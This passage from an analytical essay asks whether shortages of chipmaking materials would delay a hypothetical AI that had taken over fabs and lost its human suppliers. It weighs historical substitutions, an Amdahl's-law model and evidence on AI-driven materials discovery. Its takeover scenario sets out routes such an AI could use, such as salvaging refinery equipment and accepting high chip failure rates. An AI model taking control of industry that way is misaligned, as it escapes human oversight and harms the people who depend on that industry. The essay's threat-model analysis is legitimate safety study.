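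One way to reduce this bias is to study shortages before their outcomes are known. *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock* (Liang, June 2026) reported a shortage of tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that fabs use to make metal connections inside chips. Stocks were low, and producers could add little capacity in the short term. This shortage should be included in the sample regardless of how it ends.

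Most of the modern cutoffs were also incomplete. Korea could still buy hydrogen fluoride from China and Taiwan, and chipmakers elsewhere could still buy some neon. The United States also imported over 580,000 long tons of natural rubber between 1942 and 1945, and would have run out without those imports. An AI that lost every human supplier at once would have only its own stocks to use until it found replacements.

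A more serious difference is that every successful replacement drew on a working industrial society. The rubber programme needed boilers, pumps, valves, heat exchangers and stainless steel, and competed with the aviation-fuel programme for them. Soulbrain needed builders, electricity and customers with test equipment. An AI with a few fabs and no wider industry would have to make or salvage all of this, so replacing a material could take it much longer than it took Korea.

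But an AI in that position would also lack most of the other things a chip industry needs, so the material might still not be what delayed it. The slower replacement would matter most to an AI that had taken over working fabs, because it would have no one to buy a distillation column from.

Even then, the AI would have two advantages over the people in these cases. Unless a war had destroyed existing plants, its robots could take pumps and columns from a disused refinery. It would also need much less material. The American rubber programme had to supply a country of over 130 million people. Even in 1942, when it had barely begun, the programme made about ten times as much GR-S by weight as the quartz needed for a year of AI chips.

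## What greater intelligence can and cannot speed up

People planned and managed every replacement in the historical cases, so a superintelligent AI might do the same work much faster. According to the fifth premise of the argument from scarce materials, however, greater intelligence couldn't much shorten the physical work, because furnaces, concrete and chemical reactions take the same time however intelligent the planner is. Whether that is true depends on how much of the time in a replacement goes to thinking and how much to waiting for physical processes.

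### The four stages of a replacement

To replace a material, someone has to find a candidate, prove it in experiments, build a plant to make it, and qualify the output in a fab. The table gives an invented but plausible split of the time across these steps for a project that would take people five years.

| Stage | What sets the pace | Time for people | Physical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | Reading, calculation and ideas | 1.5 years | 0.1 years |
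| Proving it in experiments | Length of each test, and how many must follow one another | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Building the plant | Construction and deliveries of equipment | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| Qualifying the output | Time wafers take to pass through the fab | 1 year | 0.5 years |
| Total | | 5 years | 2 years |

A faster mind can speed up most of the first stage, but it has much less control over the others. For instance, a trial crucible has to sit in a furnace for the 60 to 100 hours that a 300-millimetre crystal takes to grow.

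Predicting where to find helium in Tanzania's Rift Valley was quick, but producing it has been very slow. In 2016, geologists from Oxford and Durham worked out where the gas should have collected, and samples of escaping gas supported their reasoning. In 2025, the company developing the site was still preparing to produce helium. A shortage of money, which an AI might not face, caused some of the delay, but the company also had to drill and test wells.

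Suppose a project takes people T years, a share p of that time is physical, and an AI does the thinking s times faster. The project then takes:

time = T · (p + (1 − p)/s)

For T = 5, p = 0.4 and s = 100, this gives 5 × 0.406, or about two years. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law. However fast the AI thinks, the project can't take less than T·p, which is two years here. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which cuts the project from five years to 2.3. Infinitely fast thinking would save less than four months more.

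If better planning also halves the physical part, the project takes about one year. The AI might do this by running fewer rounds of experiments, or by starting to build the plant while the trials are still running. Both sides can accept that a superintelligent AI would think extremely fast, so the dispute over the fifth premise is mostly about how far p can shrink.

Chemists already know how to make synthetic silica, so the first stage is done for quartz. Without that stage, the project in the table takes people 3.5 years, of which 1.9 are physical, so p rises to 0.54 and the AI is less than twice as fast as people. If people could replace quartz in one to three years, as the historical cases suggest, the AI would take about 7 to 20 months. When the recipe is known, the project is shorter and greater intelligence saves a smaller share of the time.

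### The case for a large physical share

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, written by a Samsung engineer, gives the most detailed argument that p is large. The engineer expects that over the next two or three years, an AI working at ten times human speed would raise annual growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% to about 17 or 18%. Capable humanoid robots wouldn't change that forecast much.

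The estimate is based on how long it takes to build a fab and get it working. Construction takes 18 to 38 months, depending on the country, and the engineer thinks AI could save three to six months through better scheduling. Concrete would still need about a month to reach full strength, and crews can't install machines until the building is ready. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for one.

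A new leading-edge fab has usually needed one to two years of trial production before enough of its chips work. Some problems appear only when the fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. An AI could analyse each trial run almost instantly, but it would still have to wait months for the next one.

Robots would not help much because machines already do nearly everything in these fabs except maintenance and repair. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so chipmakers would test robots for months before trusting them. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%.

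The estimated savings of 3 months out of 18 and 6 out of 38, with thinking ten times faster, imply a p of about 0.8 in the speed formula. The estimate for capacity growth amounts to a speed-up of 20 to 30%, which implies a p between 0.74 and 0.81. If p were that high, even infinitely fast thinking would raise growth only to between 17% and 19%. Replacing the engineer's AI with a much cleverer one would therefore make little difference unless the new one could also reduce the physical work.

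A superintelligent AI could probably speed up chipmaking to some extent, because it wouldn't have to run the industry as companies do today. It might accept a fab in which half the chips fail, which would save much of the trial production, or use electron beams instead of waiting for EUV machines. The engineer agrees that accurately simulating a whole process would also undermine the estimate, but sees no plausible way to do it.

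The estimate is also for fabs that cost $10 billion to $25 billion each, whereas a plant making a few hundred tonnes of silica a year would be small. That plant would take one to three years without an AI's help, so even if p were 0.8 for it too and an AI could save only a fifth of that time, the plant would be finished in 10 to 29 months.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made an earlier version of the sceptical case in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They gave a 46% chance that the world would massively scale up its production of chips and power by 2043, even if AI had cleared several other hurdles. They thought manufacturing would be easy if AI needed about 100,000 wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion. An AI that only replaced its worn-out chips would need 6,000 to 45,000 wafers a year, which is at the easy end of that range.

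### How fast ASML can build machines

The engineer's post gives ASML's output of EUV machines as about 65 a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is much closer to actual sales. ASML's *Financial performance* lists 48 EUV machines sold in 2025 and 44 in 2024. Of the 48 sold in 2025, 44 were the standard type, which ASML calls low-NA, and four were a newer type that prints finer patterns.

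ASML quickly raised its production plans for the standard type in 2026. In April, its managers expected to make at least 60 that year (ASML, *Transcript video Q1 2026*, 2026). By July, ASML (2026) put its capacity at around 65. It planned to add 30% in 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. Hsiao (2026) reported in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company could do this without building new cleanrooms.

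These figures give some support to both sides. The engineer would accept that manufacturing bottlenecks are mainly organisational only if ASML, with AI's help, went from 65 machines a year to over 200 within two years. ASML plans to reach only about half that. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that the company still didn't expect to meet all its customers' demand in 2027 or 2028. If ASML can't expand faster with that much demand, its suppliers and assembly times are probably real limits.

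On the other hand, 65 machines would be nearly 50% more EUV machines than ASML sold in 2025. By the end of that year ASML had sold roughly 300 in total, so another 65 would raise the total by about a fifth, slightly more than the growth the engineer expects with AI doing all the office work. The comparison is rough, because memory makers buy many of the machines and a chipmaker needs more than lithography to expand. But it suggests that strong demand alone can speed up the industry about as much as the engineer thinks AI would.

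ASML raised its plans as customers committed to orders further ahead. Part of the time a factory takes to expand is therefore spent waiting for orders, loans and permits before managers risk the money. An AI that controlled the industry could skip most of this waiting, which would reduce T itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives one to three years as the usual time to build a power plant or a high-tech factory if permits cause no delay. Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in ten months.

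### Simulation and better experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments would hold back some research. They still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, partly because overall progress depends on the average across all fields, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. This may be right about technology as a whole, but a breakthrough in mathematics can't replace a particular material that an AI needs, such as one that can hold molten silicon.

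Their other reasons apply more directly. An AI could replace some experiments with simulations and learn more from existing data. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful ones. The AI could also run many experiments at once, at first with human workers and later with robots.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse put this into an equation. Leaving out a term for ideas getting harder to find, the rate of progress is proportional to:

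(C^0.7 · P^0.3)^0.75

C is the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending, and the 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If P stays fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking. The table compares this with the speed formula for a physical share of 0.3.

| Increase in thinking | Speed-up by the formula, p = 0.3 | Speed-up by MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation |
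|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
| 100 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 1 million times | 3.3 times | about 1,400 times |

The two models give nearly the same result for an AI that does ten times as much thinking as people, but vastly different results for a superintelligent one. In the speed formula, nothing can make up for physical time, while in the equation, enough thought can always make up for a lack of laboratories and equipment. Neither is entirely right, because thought cannot make a crystal grow in a minute but can reduce the number of crystals that someone has to grow. The 0.7 also measures how research organisations spend money, which is a poor guide to how long a single project has to wait.

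AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example of computation replacing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken laboratories about 80. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades, and an AI would need comparable data to simulate a fab. Chipmakers have a lot of this data and keep it secret from one another, so an AI that controlled several companies' fabs could learn from more of it than any engineer has seen. However, the engineer points out that sensors often miss the cause of a defect, and no analysis of the data could then identify it.

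Running experiments in parallel can save a lot of time even without better simulation. Suppose one of 1,000 steps is causing a defect and each test run takes three months. If engineers change half of the suspect steps at a time and check whether the defect disappears, they need ten runs in a row, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the search takes two and a half years. They could instead divide the steps into 32 groups and change a different group on each of 31 batches at the same time. One run would identify the group and a second would identify the step, which would take six months in total.

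The faster search uses 62 batches instead of ten. At 25 wafers a batch, it needs 1,550 wafers, which take two to four quartz crucibles to make. An AI short of quartz could easily spare those crucibles, though a company might not want to give up that much production. Real defects are harder to trace than this, because two steps may cause a defect only in combination, and 1,000 steps make nearly 500,000 pairs. Parallel testing still helps, but the AI would need more runs and many more wafers.

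Engineers can also speed up some slow processes. To test whether a chip will last for years, they run it hot. With a typical activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts in Black's equation, wires wear out about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C, so a standard 1,000-hour test simulates about nine years of use. The method has limits, because too much heat breaks chips in ways that normal use wouldn't. But without it, the nine-year wait might have seemed like a physical delay that no intelligence could shorten.

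### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Running a fab also takes knowledge that isn't in any manual. Lee gave the example of workers in Taiwan who know that a particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a particular problem. An AI without this knowledge would have to rediscover it through physical trial runs, which would take extra time.

Cotra and Lee debated whether companies would train AIs to do this work before any crisis. Lee wondered whether it would pay, since machines already do most routine tasks in a fab and replacing the remaining people might not speed it up much. Lee suspected that fabs are hard to build in America mainly because Taiwanese experts' knowledge is hard to pass on. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply, so anything that helped build and staff more fabs would be very profitable. Lee agreed that people would push for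 this.

Cotra also expects AIs to pick up unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and practice. Samsung's experience is a reason to doubt that this would be enough. Its engineers have the same EUV machines as TSMC's and can read and experiment too, but a much lower share of its chips work. TSMC's own expansion, however, suggests that experienced people can bring manufacturing know-how to a new fab. In 2023 the company blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays at its first fab in Arizona, and it sent experienced staff from Taiwan to help. The fab began volume production in late 2024, and TSMC reported that about the same share of its chips worked as in Taiwan.

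An AI could transfer skills much more easily than TSMC, which had to fly people across the Pacific. Once one copy had learned to run a machine, every other copy could have the same skill within hours. This advantage would be greatest if companies had already trained AIs in working fabs, as Cotra expects. An AI that took over fabs without such training would have to learn from existing data and its own mistakes.

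The better an AI is at acquiring skill, the more likely it is that a material, rather than a lack of know-how, will hold it up. In the earlier example, a material takes six years to replace, everything else takes four, and the stock lasts one, so production stops for a year. If greater intelligence cuts the four years to one, because the main difficulty was skill, but cuts the six years only to four, because most of that time was physical, the AI starts making chips after one year, runs out of the material after two, and starts again after four. The gap grows from one year to two, even though the AI has made more chips by any given date than it would have otherwise.

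### AI and new materials so far

Recent work on AI-guided materials discovery gives some evidence about how much each stage can speed up. Reports in this field often call a material "discovered" when a computer has only predicted it. A material is predicted when a calculation shows that it might be stable and useful, synthesised when a laboratory has made a sample, and manufactured when a plant produces it in useful quantities.

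Predicting new materials has become very fast. In 2025, researchers at MIT and their colleagues used AI to generate over 10 million candidate crystals with atomic patterns that might produce unusual magnetic behaviour. About a million passed a stability check. The team ran detailed simulations of 26,000 of these, found magnetism in 41% of them, and then made two of the materials. Their properties largely matched the predictions, though two is a very small sample of the million candidates.

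MacAskill and Moorhouse cite one study to support their claim that simulation could replace experiments in materials science. The study describes MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes crystals with requested properties. The researchers made one of the proposed crystals, and its stiffness came within 20% of the target. A chemist later pointed out that the compound was already known and in the system's training data. MatterGen is useful for finding candidates, but this result gives little reason to think that researchers can skip making and measuring them.

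Automated laboratories have sped up the second stage as well. In 2025, another MIT team connected AI models to robots that made and tested catalysts for a kind of fuel cell. In three months the system tried more than 900 compositions and ran 3,500 tests. The best catalyst combined eight elements and gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. A laboratory at North Carolina State University measured chemical reactions continuously as the ingredients changed, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish, and collected at least ten times as much data as it had with its earlier method.

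OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a similar result in February 2026. GPT-5 designed experiments for an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making a protein fell by 40%. This was biochemistry, not materials science, but it is a clear example of running many experiments at once to reduce the number of rounds. Photoresist makers go through hundreds of test cycles with a chipmaker, and the same approach might help them if most of the tests are short. It would help less if every test needed a full wafer run.

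| Project | Predicted or screened | Made and tested | Manufactured at the time of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic crystals, MIT (2025) | Over 10 million | 2 | None |
| MatterGen, Microsoft (2025) | Many | 1 | None |
| Fuel-cell catalysts, MIT (2025) | Not the main method | Over 900 | None |

Microsoft came somewhat closer to a practical product with a data-centre coolant announced in May 2025. Its AI tools took about 200 hours to find a promising liquid without PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine chemicals, and the company had a working sample in under four months. That is quick for the first two stages together. But much work remains between a sample that can cool one computer and a chemical plant, and Microsoft's announcement didn't include a plant.

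Evidence from industry is weaker still. In 2024, an MIT doctoral student reported that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more materials with an AI tool. The result attracted wide attention, but MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

All the clear gains are in finding candidates and testing samples, and none of these projects sped up building a plant or qualifying a material. This is only weak evidence that AI can't speed up those later stages, because new materials have typically taken 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to the market. Even if AI had made the whole process several times faster, a material first made in 2025 wouldn't normally be in mass production by the end of 2026.

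These results matter more for photoresist than for quartz, because quartz has a known substitute. They might also help with helium if an AI could design an etching process that needs less cooling.
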